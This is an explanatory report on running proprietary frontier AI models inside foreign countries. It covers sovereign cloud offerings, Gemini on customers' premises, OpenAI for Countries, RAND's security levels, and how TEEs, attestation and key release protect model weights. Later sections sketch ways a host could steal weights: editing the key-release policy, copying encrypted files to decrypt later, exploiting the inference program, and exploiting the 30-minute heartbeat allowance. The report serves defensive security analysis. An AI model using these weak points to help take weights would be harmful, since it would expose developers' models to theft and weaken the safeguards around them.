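# Running frontier AI models on hardware inside foreign countries: what the host can reach

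## What it means to run a frontier model in a customer's country

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Most customers never hold a copy of one. They send requests over the internet to a data centre that the developer owns or rents, where the model runs and returns answers. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. AI developers and cloud companies now also offer to run the model on hardware inside the customer's own country, sometimes in a building that belongs to the customer's government. The hardware may have to stay in contact with the vendor (a connected deployment), or it may have no link to the vendor or the internet (an air-gapped deployment). Either way, the developer has to send its most valuable asset, the model itself, abroad.

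Governments want local deployment partly to keep citizens' records and state papers inside the country (data residency), and partly to keep the service running if relations with the vendor's government deteriorate. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes two American powers: the "long arm", the power to force American providers to hand over data they hold abroad, and the "kill switch", the power to cut off foreign customers through sanctions or export controls. The US used the second power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for everyone, and access returned about two weeks later, after the administration relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). A Brookings commentary argued that the episode strengthened ambitions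 for "AI sovereignty" that distrust of the United States had already prompted. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes between depending on a service that foreigners operate and possessing an artefact that the country can run under its own control. A proprietary model on local hardware is somewhere between the two, because the country has the machine but the vendor tries to keep the model inside it secret. The longer a site can run without its vendor, the better protected the customer is against a cut-off, but the less the vendor can do if the customer turns against it.

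### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on hiding models and user data from the operators of the machines, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. To produce an answer, the computer combines the weights with numbers that represent the user's request, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture is the order and layout of those operations. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without its developer.

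*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights file first. Training the weights takes chips, data and research, and a rival would need all three to reproduce them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

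A criminal gang would struggle to get the computing power needed to run a stolen frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its Kimi K3. Computing power would be much easier to secure for a state that already has a working installation of the model on its soil.

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can suspend an abusive customer, watch for suspicious requests, or withdraw the model altogether. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. Whoever holds that copy can duplicate it without limit, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A stolen model loses some of its value as newer models overtake it, but the developer can't speed that up. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most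 capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases it cites are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when engineers round each weight to four bits, so a much smaller file may be enough. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the work among specialised parts. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might have dangerous capabilities, though it treats this as a possibility to plan for and says that the field is young.

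### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Encryption protects the weights while they sit on a disk or travel over a cable, but not while the model is running, because each multiplication needs the actual number. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer calculate on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands. So wherever a model is answering questions, its weights are present in readable form somewhere in the hardware.

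The weights also stay on the hardware for a long time. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in AI chips' memory, contrasts this with training, when the weights change continually. An inference service loads one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and may answer millions of requests from it. An adversary with access to the chip or its connections can therefore read the same data repeatedly and piece together a full copy from partial captures. *CloakLM* is about ordinary commercial clouds, where the model's developer controls the software and a cloud company owns the servers. A site abroad has the same split, but a government also backs whoever owns the servers.

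Chip makers address this problem with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Two mechanisms let a company rely on a TEE from a distance. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. In key release, the company sends its weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only after that check succeeds. The model inside the TEE still works on unencrypted weights, as Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, says in its summary. The security of the weights therefore depends on how well the TEE resists attack by someone who owns the building.

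### Three parties, and a customer who can be two of them

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an inference service as involving three parties who need not trust one another. The model owner is the company that built the model, and it wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner is the user, who wants to hide the requests and answers. The service provider runs the hardware. It has no comparable secret to protect, but it wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot see theirs.

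A cloud company has a commercial reason not to take a client's model, because it sells to many developers and users and taking one client's model would scare off the rest. The design paper also applies its scheme to hardware on a customer's premises, where a developer would like to deploy a model "without sharing the model with the customer".

Suppose the customer is a defence ministry. It is the data owner, since the documents and questions are its own. Who operates the hardware depends on the contract. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the market for sovereign clouds (cloud services arranged so that a country's data, and sometimes their operation, stay under its control) into three tiers. In the first, the American cloud company still runs everything but adds technical controls for the customer. In the second, a local company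 operates the cloud with American technology. In the third, cleared local personnel manage a disconnected installation on the customer's premises or in a secure facility. If those personnel work for the ministry, the ministry is also the service provider. Its state makes the law that applies in the building, commands the police and the intelligence services, and appoints the judges who would hear the model owner's complaint.

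From here on, "host" means that state together with any local operator it can direct. All three tiers have a host, because even a site run entirely by American staff is on another country's territory. In the disconnected tier, though, nobody on site has a business that depends on keeping the model owner's secret. A government may have excellent reasons to keep it anyway, such as wanting the next model or valuing its alliance with Washington, but those reasons are diplomatic and can change with an election or a war.

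The parties' wishes also begin to conflict. The ministry wants the vendor to see none of its requests. The vendor would like to see at least some of them, since RAND recommends monitoring requests for attempts to extract or imitate a model and blocking those attempts. On an air-gapped site, the ministry gets its wish by default because the vendor has no remote access to the requests.

### The five security levels

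Most discussion of how well a developer must guard its weights uses a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale defines each level by the attackers a system at that level should withstand, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should withstand |
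|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups with ample resources, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year |
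| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

TEEs first appear in RAND's scheme at SL4, with three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed code that has been audited in advance and outputs nothing but the model's answers. SL5 keeps these conditions and adds far stricter isolation. In 2024, RAND wrote that the TEEs then available in AI chips lacked the physical protection it required, and that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

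Two later works build on the scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, rename the original steps "weight security levels" and add a parallel set for training know-how. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, try to turn the top level into requirements that companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also report that commercial chip makers still leave physical attacks out of the threats their products should resist. Protection against physical attacks, the condition that matters most for a machine in a foreign building, was unmet in 2024 and remained unmet in March 2026.

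The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about its upper end. Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The scale is also hard to apply to sites abroad, because it ranks attackers mainly by skill, money and infrastructure, while a host's main advantage is access. RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes getting past guards, bribing staff, breaking into hardware and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site. A foreign spy service has to do these things in secret, but a host that runs the building can skip several of them. A state with middling technical ability might therefore threaten a model on its own soil more than a far stronger state could from outside.

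RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign nation is stealing weights covertly, and it cautions that organisations in countries whose intelligence services act on their own soil will have a significantly harder time. The warning concerns companies based in such countries, but the reasoning also applies to a company that places its model in one. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes that the developer vets everyone with unescorted access and never lets anyone enter alone, but at an air-gapped government site the host would do the vetting.

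### What there is to take

A site of this kind may expose four things.

- The weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that they give a thief immediate capability: the thief can run the model, or adapt it, without any further research.
- Prompts and logs, meaning what users asked, what the model answered, and what the system recorded about both. These matter first to the data owner. They can matter to the model owner too, because a large collection of answers can serve to train an imitation, a technique called distillation.
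- Fine-tuning files. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, often the customer's own, and it leaves behind that data and either a new checkpoint or an adapter, a small file of changes that works together with the original weights.
- Training know-how, the methods by which a developer builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the capacity to build frontier AI rather than to use one instance of it. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to profit from such methods. Some of them show in the weights, and others concern how to run a model cheaply, so a site that never trains anything may still hold a few.

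The host can open the machine, so its access to these depends on the locks the vendor designed. That access bears on a claim often made in favour of such deployments, that an inference-only site is safer to place abroad than a training site. An inference-only site runs finished models and does no training or fine-tuning, while a training site is where developers build or substantially retrain them. The inference-only site can do without nearly all of the code, data and unfinished checkpoints from which a rival could learn how to build such models. But it keeps the finished weights in memory, unchanged, for as long as the service is up. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues places training, fine-tuning and inference on the most sensitive models inside the same isolated enclaves, under the same rules.

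## Which products place model weights abroad, and who runs the hardware

Many products sold as "sovereign AI" never place a proprietary model's weights abroad, while others place them on a server that the customer owns and keeps in its own building. The products differ in whether the weights are physically in the country and who operates the machine that holds them. Vendors' announcements mostly cover where the customer's data goes instead.

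A vendor can store a customer's conversations in the customer's country while keeping the model and its weights at home. But if the vendor promises to process requests in that country, the model and its weights have to be there too. Meinhardt and colleagues place Microsoft's newer commitments to local inference in their first tier of sovereign clouds, in which the American company keeps running everything. A customer can therefore bring proprietary weights into its country without asking for its own hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues also report that OpenAI lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process data locally. If processing includes running the model, OpenAI's weights are already in data centres on both continents, though an outsider can't tell from "Europe" which country's police could enter the building.

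### The three tiers from the model owner's side

Meinhardt and colleagues based their tiers on customers' worries about American power, so a company worried about the security of its weights has to rank the tiers in reverse.

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, in the first tier, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time. Those keys protect the customer's data from Microsoft but don't protect a model from the customer. However, the customer isn't near the hardware, because Microsoft's staff run it.

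In the second tier, a local company operates the cloud. France has two such operators: S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls and which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT firms that uses Microsoft's. This arrangement is meant to put the cloud beyond the reach of American orders by keeping the American company's staff out of the data centre. At Google Cloud Dedicated, the product behind S3NS's service, local experts hired under local law handle everything from physical security to administration, and Google Cloud says its standard operators have no direct access. If a secret model were placed in such a cloud, the people controlling the hardware would be subject to the host country's courts.

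The AWS European Sovereign Cloud only partly fits this tier. Meinhardt and colleagues include it because EU residents run it separately from the rest of Amazon's cloud, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries. They judge that it protects customers from the US government less well than the partner-owned clouds do. Amazon's ownership might lead a model owner to prefer it, because an American company still employs the operators, although they live within reach of European authorities.

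The third tier consists of disconnected installations such as the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud (Google's cloud software on a customer's premises), Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud and AWS's Top Secret Regions. Known users include British intelligence agencies, which use AWS, and Malaysia, where the company DNeX operates the systems. Meinhardt and colleagues left this tier off their maps because so little about it is public, and many of the installations are classified. A disconnected cloud may hold only databases and ordinary software, so a contract for one is weak evidence that it contains a frontier model's secret weights.

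The table applies the two questions to the main offers. OpenAI for Countries is that company's programme of partnerships with governments.

| Offering | Are secret weights in the country? | Who runs the hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency that covers storage only | Not needed | The vendor, possibly elsewhere |
| Vendor-operated cloud that promises local inference | Yes, for the models it serves there | The vendor |
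| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Only if AWS serves proprietary models from it | AWS subsidiaries, with staff resident in the EU |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | Planned for Gemini, no launch date | A local partner |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Yes | The customer owns the server, Google manages the software |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Yes | Google or the customer's side, depending on the contract |
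| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud, AWS Top Secret Regions | Depends on the models installed | Cleared local personnel |
| OpenAI for Countries, with a data centre | Yes, once the site serves OpenAI's models | Varies by project |
| OpenAI for Countries, education only | Not needed | OpenAI and its suppliers |
| Open-weight model on local servers | There are none to protect | Whoever owns the servers |

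The table has no row for Anthropic because the survey by Meinhardt and colleagues covers the flagship offers of only five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI.

### Gemini in the customer's building

Google's Gemini is the clearest case of secret weights on customers' premises. In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), writing as the head of that product in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, explained that organisations required to keep their data on site had until then been limited to open-source models and tools. Google therefore has a commercial reason to accept the risk, since it would otherwise have to leave these customers to models that anyone can download.

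According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), Google released the air-gapped version of Gemini for general use on 27 August 2025, with the connected version still in preview. Google named five early customers, including the Japanese telecoms operator KDDI and the African cloud and security business Liquid C2. The other three were Singapore government agencies, two of which do security work. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT) builds technology for the defence ministry, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) serves the police and other public-safety forces. The third, GovTech, builds the government's digital services. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* linked all three agencies to the air-gapped version.

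An outsider who knows that CSIT bought Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped still can't tell whether Google's staff or Singapore's have the administrator's password. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* distinguish sites that Google operates from sites where the customer has to download the software and updates that Google makes available. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that, in the second arrangement, someone downloads the software on a connected computer and carries it into the site on a portable drive.

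*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped product as running on hardware that Google supplies and the connected one as running on the customer's own. For the connected product, the customer has to buy and install a server built to an exact specification, a Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, before a Google technician visits to install the software. The server then needs a constant internet connection. Google can monitor it from outside, which it can't do with an air-gapped machine. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the server "Google-managed hardware", meaning that Google looks after it, although the customer owns it. Each deployment is a single server, so a complete copy of a Gemini model sits in one machine that belongs to the customer.

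Users can also get Gemini through a third company. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, has offered both versions since April 2026. It tells customers that Gemini will run on their own infrastructure and also that it will run inside Cirrascale's. According to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), the customer's infrastructure is in Cirrascale's data centres, which helps to reconcile the two statements. "On-premises" can therefore mean a reseller's premises, and whether such a sale puts weights abroad depends on where the reseller's building is. Google may prefer this arrangement to a server in a ministry, since a reseller could lose other clients.

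At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Google announced plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, the partner-operated cloud, which would go further towards local control. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the local operator can run that cloud for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and, in extreme circumstances, can block updates on its own authority. The 12-month figure is specified for the cloud as a whole. Gemini could keep answering during such a break only if its weights were inside the partner's data centres.

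Google Cloud says the partner reviews and approves whatever enters or leaves, even in normal times. Software updates are one of the few ways a vendor can change a machine that its staff cannot log in to, so a partner that can refuse updates has a good deal of practical power over the model. Google has not yet given a launch date, and 葉 reports that the company told partners not to assume that existing certifications would cover Gemini in strictly regulated countries such as France, where new deployments will need approval project by project.

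The number of states that could become hosts this way is hard to estimate. Google Cloud lists Dedicated as available in France, through S3NS, and in preview in Germany. Google Cloud (2025) names operating partners for its sovereign products in several more countries, including Spain, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Japan, but these partners do not necessarily run Dedicated clouds.

### How old the models on site are

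A vendor's potential loss depends on which model it installs. Google's August 2025 release offered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the smaller and cheaper line. In April 2026 Sambi announced that "the latest Gemini Flash models" were available in preview to connected customers, alongside existing support for air-gapped ones, but gave no version number. Google Cloud's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both statements may be correct, because the preview was for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the list is for the H200 server. The public record names no version later than 2.5 for air-gapped sites.

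By November 2026, customers of Google's ordinary cloud had newer models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 23 November 2026 announce support for Gemini 4 Neon in CodeMender, a tool that finds and fixes software flaws, and list Gemini 3.8 Flash as the tool's default. A connected customer still using 2.5 Flash that month had a model at least fifteen months old and two generations behind. Google Cloud had announced in April that it would retire the 2.5 models from its own service on 16 October 2026. If it kept to that date, any customer still running 2.5 Flash on its own premises afterward was using a model that Google no longer served from its cloud.

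The on-site model may also do less than the cloud version. When Shirodkar announced the product, the advertised models could take in a million tokens of text at once. Cirrascale promises buyers "No capability compromise", but Google lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k" for the connected version, which appears to mean a limit of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth as much.

The lag protects Google to some extent, because a thief who copied such a server in late 2026 would get an older model that no longer counted as frontier. The lag may simply result from having to fit each model to hardware that customers have already bought, and Google is not committed to keeping it. Customers want the lag eliminated, and the April preview was a step towards that. If Google succeeds, each installation will hold more valuable weights than it does now.

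### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has approached foreign governments with large data centres and national partnerships. When Google released its on-site product in 2025, CIO Dive carried a remark that OpenAI "currently does not have this approach". OpenAI instead offered OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its programme for building very large data centres (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help partner countries build data centres at home, to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and to raise a start-up fund with them. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate elsewhere. OpenAI's first goal was ten projects.

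Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 deals by June 2026, of which roughly ten involve computing hardware. About half of the 18 involve Stargate, and one is a separate computing investment in Australia. Six cover only education, which doesn't require model weights to be in the country because schools can use ChatGPT over the internet.

Many of the announcements are mainly about localisation, which means adapting ChatGPT to a country's language and public services. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Germany's and Argentina's announcements as examples that stress tailored tools for the public sector. Iceland contributed language data in its partnership, an example of how a country short of capital can get access in exchange for something other than money. An adapted ChatGPT can run in a data centre anywhere, so a promise to customise it does not determine where the weights are held.

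A Stargate site that serves OpenAI's models must have the weights on site, but the partner country doesn't get to handle them. It cannot retrain the model independently, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI's offers do not let customers inspect or modify the underlying systems. The host does have authority over the land, the local staff and any local partner. OpenAI works with telecoms operators and cloud companies as well as governments, so who would have the keys to the server room can differ from one project to the next.

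The Stargate projects also make it harder to separate inference-only sites from training sites because, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, they typically involve clusters of chips designed for both. A data centre that at first only answers a country's ChatGPT requests could later train or retrain models without new buildings, so its present use is a poor guide to what it may eventually contain.

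OpenAI's first major partner abroad was the United Arab Emirates, which the American organisation Freedom House classifies as "not free". OpenAI defended the choice by arguing that partnerships with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. Several of its plans have shrunk. By July 2026, OpenAI had itself decided to shelve Stargate UK and had begun to distance itself from large projects in Norway and the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that it may be retreating from building infrastructure, or may want to look financially disciplined before it sells shares to the public. Neither explanation concerns protecting weights, but a model can't be exposed at a data centre that is never built, and OpenAI's weights have reached fewer places than it has announced.

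### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse the vendors of "sovereignty washing", or selling continued dependence as independence. Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the products keep citizens' data and government records in the country, and that some give local developers their first real access to AI chips, but object that the customer ends up more tied to the vendor than before. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch away, and one that relies on Stargate could find that OpenAI is its only route to frontier AI. Switching to a rival of similar size hardly helps, because those rivals are also American. The researchers' institute at Stanford has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four advises Google, which would be more worrying if they had judged the vendors more favorably.

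The charge also concerns American law. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a guide that graded seven large cloud companies on control and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act, the US law that lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues describe clouds run by local partners as a shield against such demands, but they are less hopeful about the first tier. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the exposure remains.

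The vendors reply that control comes in degrees and that customers can choose how much they need. Google Cloud says it matches the level of control to the sensitivity of the data, and it presents interoperability, the ability to work with other suppliers' systems, as the real guarantee of choice. Marianne Janik, a Google Cloud vice president, said in Brussels that bringing Gemini to partner-run clouds would free customers from choosing between advanced AI and control. OpenAI concedes more, saying that most countries cannot realistically have a frontier model of their own and should aim for access adapted to their needs.

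Many of the restrictions critics dislike also keep the weights secret. A customer that could inspect the model, alter it and keep it running without the vendor's consent would in effect possess it. A vendor can let the customer own the building, hire the operators and hold the keys to the customer's own data, and Google is now moving in that direction. But a vendor that gave the customer the same control over the model would no longer have a proprietary product.

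### Models with no secret weights

Open-weight models avoid this conflict because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A host that copies the weights from a local server gains nothing it couldn't already have had. The customer's prompts, documents and fine-tuning files still need protecting. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-weight models to governments that want to depend less on foreign developers, but warn that running them at scale usually still takes foreign chips and cloud services. Google sells both kinds of model on Google Distributed Cloud, where Sambi offers customers "a choice of Gemini or open models". How much Google has to lose if a host copies the weights on a server may therefore depend on which model the server runs.

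Nvidia's "AI factories" are ready-made data centres for AI, which national telecoms companies often operate. They give countries computing power without placing secret model weights there. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories built or under way in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia also promotes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, to these countries' governments. The sites still matter for the security of other companies' models, because a country could use them to run a stolen copy.

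Meinhardt and colleagues cite France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha as developers that release models openly. The Canadian company Cohere is acquiring Aleph Alpha and presents itself to governments as an alternative to large American companies. If Cohere installed a model with secret weights in a German ministry, it would face a foreign host, as Google does in Singapore. If Mistral did the same in a French ministry, the host would be its own government, which already has legal power over Mistral's headquarters and staff.

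## How encrypted weights are delivered, unlocked and shut off

A company that installs a proprietary model abroad sends the weights in encrypted form and tries to keep control of the decryption key. The customer may own the building, the server and the disk that holds the encrypted file, and still be unable to read the model. Nvidia makes the GPUs (graphics processors, the usual kind of AI accelerator) in Google's on-site servers. It calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers, and in 2026 it published a reference design (a pattern for other companies to build from) that aims to prevent it. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the design promises vendors of frontier models exclusive control of their weights on a customer's machine. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI (the developer of the Grok models) already use the underlying technology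 to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

### From the model owner to a working server

The model owner encrypts the weights and separately prepares the software that will run them as a disk image for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one. Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits this image to the inference program, the attestation software and a few supporting parts, with remote login disabled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any secrets in the image, because whoever receives it can examine its contents.

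An attacker's first opportunity is the computer where the owner builds the image. An intruder there can add code that copies the weights out once the machine running the image has decrypted them. Every later check would pass, because those checks only establish that the machine is running the image the owner approved. The customer worries that the owner has hidden something in the image that leaks the customer's requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that produces an identical file every time, so each party can compile the source code itself and compare the results. A ministry could then inspect the program without seeing the weights.

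Encryption commonly uses one key to encrypt the weights and a second to encrypt the first key. The encrypted first key can travel with the file, while the second stays in a key manager, a service that stores keys and controls who may use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. Separate keys let an owner cut off one site without disturbing the rest. But they limit the damage from a theft less than they would for ordinary data, because every site running the same model holds the same weights and a thief needs to decrypt only one copy.

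The host can copy the encrypted file on the day it arrives, and the owner would probably never know. The copy is useless until the host gets a key, finds a flaw in the key manager or benefits from an advance in code-breaking. Security engineers call this strategy of copying data now and waiting for a way to read it "harvest now, decrypt later". A long wait favors the model owner, because a model decrypted after ten years will be ten years old.

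The site's operator then starts the virtual machine as a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. During start-up, the system measures the software by computing a short fingerprint of each component. Changing a driver or a configuration file changes the fingerprint. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes tests in which the machine must fail to get a key because someone has altered the disk image or just the number of virtual processors. An operator can still start an altered machine, but its fingerprints will not match the original's. Debug mode lets an engineer watch a program from outside, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a machine in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

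The next step is attestation, in which a program called the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine returns signed evidence that includes the number and describes its processor, GPUs and software. Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot replay an old answer. The evidence must cover both the processor and the GPUs because, according to Intel, a GPU's protected mode relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data passing between them. For servers with eight GPUs, Nvidia offers a mode that places all eight, and the four switches that connect them, inside one confidential virtual machine.

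To forge this evidence, an attacker would need a signing key that the verifier trusts, obtained either from the chip maker or from inside a genuine chip. The model owner also has to trust a good deal that it cannot check. The protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs is proprietary and lacks public specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed how it works from scattered documents and experiments. When the security firm CENSUS evaluated attestation for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs on Google's cloud, it used the two manufacturers' own verification services, along with open-source tools.

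The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements that count as correct. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. If the evidence passes, the key manager releases the decryption key for the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to do this without exposing the key to the operator. The virtual machine creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The key manager uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key. Only the machine holding the private key can open the reply, so the operator can't read it even though it travels over the operator's network.

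Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the model without breaking any of this cryptography, by adding a rule that sends the key somewhere else. In their example, a thief who steals an administrator account at a cloud company finds the encrypted weights and gains access to them with one edit. In a foreign ministry, a member of staff might instead be lawfully instructed to make the edit.

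Once it has the key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights into protected memory, loads them onto the GPUs and starts answering requests. The inference program is now the part most exposed to the customer, because it has to process whatever users send. If it has a flaw in how it reads requests, a carefully crafted request could take over the program inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Nvidia's design is not meant to protect against such flaws or against physical attacks, which the next section covers.

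### Who is trusted with what

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties and sets out what each should never get.

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Deciding what data goes in and what the system may log | Readable weights, model keys, the model's internals |
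| Platform operator | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct implementation, measurement and patching | Model keys, unless it runs a trusted key-release service |
| Application developer | Permissions and logging under the data owner's policy | Readable weights, model keys |
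| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy correctly and auditing it | Running the host machine or the virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Sending authorised inputs | The model's internals, administrative control |

At a disconnected government site, one ministry can be the data owner, platform operator, application developer and end user. The design can tolerate this because none of those four roles is allowed to have the weights or the keys. It becomes fragile if the ministry is also the key-release authority, because the ministry could then approve a tampered software image and run it. Nvidia separates the key-release role from the operation of the machines, and lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop.

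In the main sequence in Nvidia's instructions, the model provider loads its keys and release policy into a key manager on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses products from the security company Fortanix, which the customer can use as a hosted service or install locally. In this version, the model provider controls the policy on model keys and the customer controls the infrastructure. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a variant for Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines. In this variant, the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values, which determine what software may receive the key. A host acting as platform operator would therefore help write the list of permitted software, and the model provider would have to rely on its own release policy to exclude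 anything it hadn't approved.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key manager:

- In the model owner's account with the cloud company that runs the inference service. This is the most convenient choice, but the cloud company has physical and network access to the key manager and could bypass its rules.
- On a machine that belongs to the model owner. The host can't edit the policy there, but the keys have to cross an outside network, and the owner has to build the key manager and its attestation checks correctly.
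- Inside the TEE that runs the model. The key never leaves protected hardware, which is what RAND requires for its two highest security levels. Some current TEEs have no lasting protected storage, so the owner may have to keep the key manager running continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory.

They judge that the model owner loses its assurance if another party controls the key manager and only software rules protect it. Nvidia's on-site key manager can avoid that objection if it keeps keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can enforce rules even against the people who run it. The owner would still rely on a device in the host's building, and on having set its rules so that nobody at the site can change them.

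### Gemini's connected server

Google chose to keep the attestation link running all the time. Before ordering Gemini for the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, a customer has to send Google the service tags and other hardware identifiers of its Dell server. Google therefore knows which machine the customer will use, and its technician sees that machine when installing the software. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel certification service and has to give Google the access keys for it.

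Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines on this server, and Google's attestation service exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with them. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes. The customer has to contact its Google representative to resolve an attestation failure.

Google can stop a running server by ending the heartbeat, whereas withdrawing the key may have no effect until the next restart. In Nvidia's failure tests, a key that the model provider has disabled stops decryption "during boot or startup", but a machine that has already received its key has the weights in memory.

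The heartbeat is less useful against theft, because it establishes only that the server is reachable and that its software passes attestation. Someone who could read the memory without disturbing either could keep the server connected and take as long as necessary. The 30-minute allowance lets the service survive an ordinary network fault, but it would also let a host disconnect the machine for 25 minutes at a time without stopping the service. Google has published no rule on monitoring for repeated gaps like these, so it is unclear whether it would notice and object.

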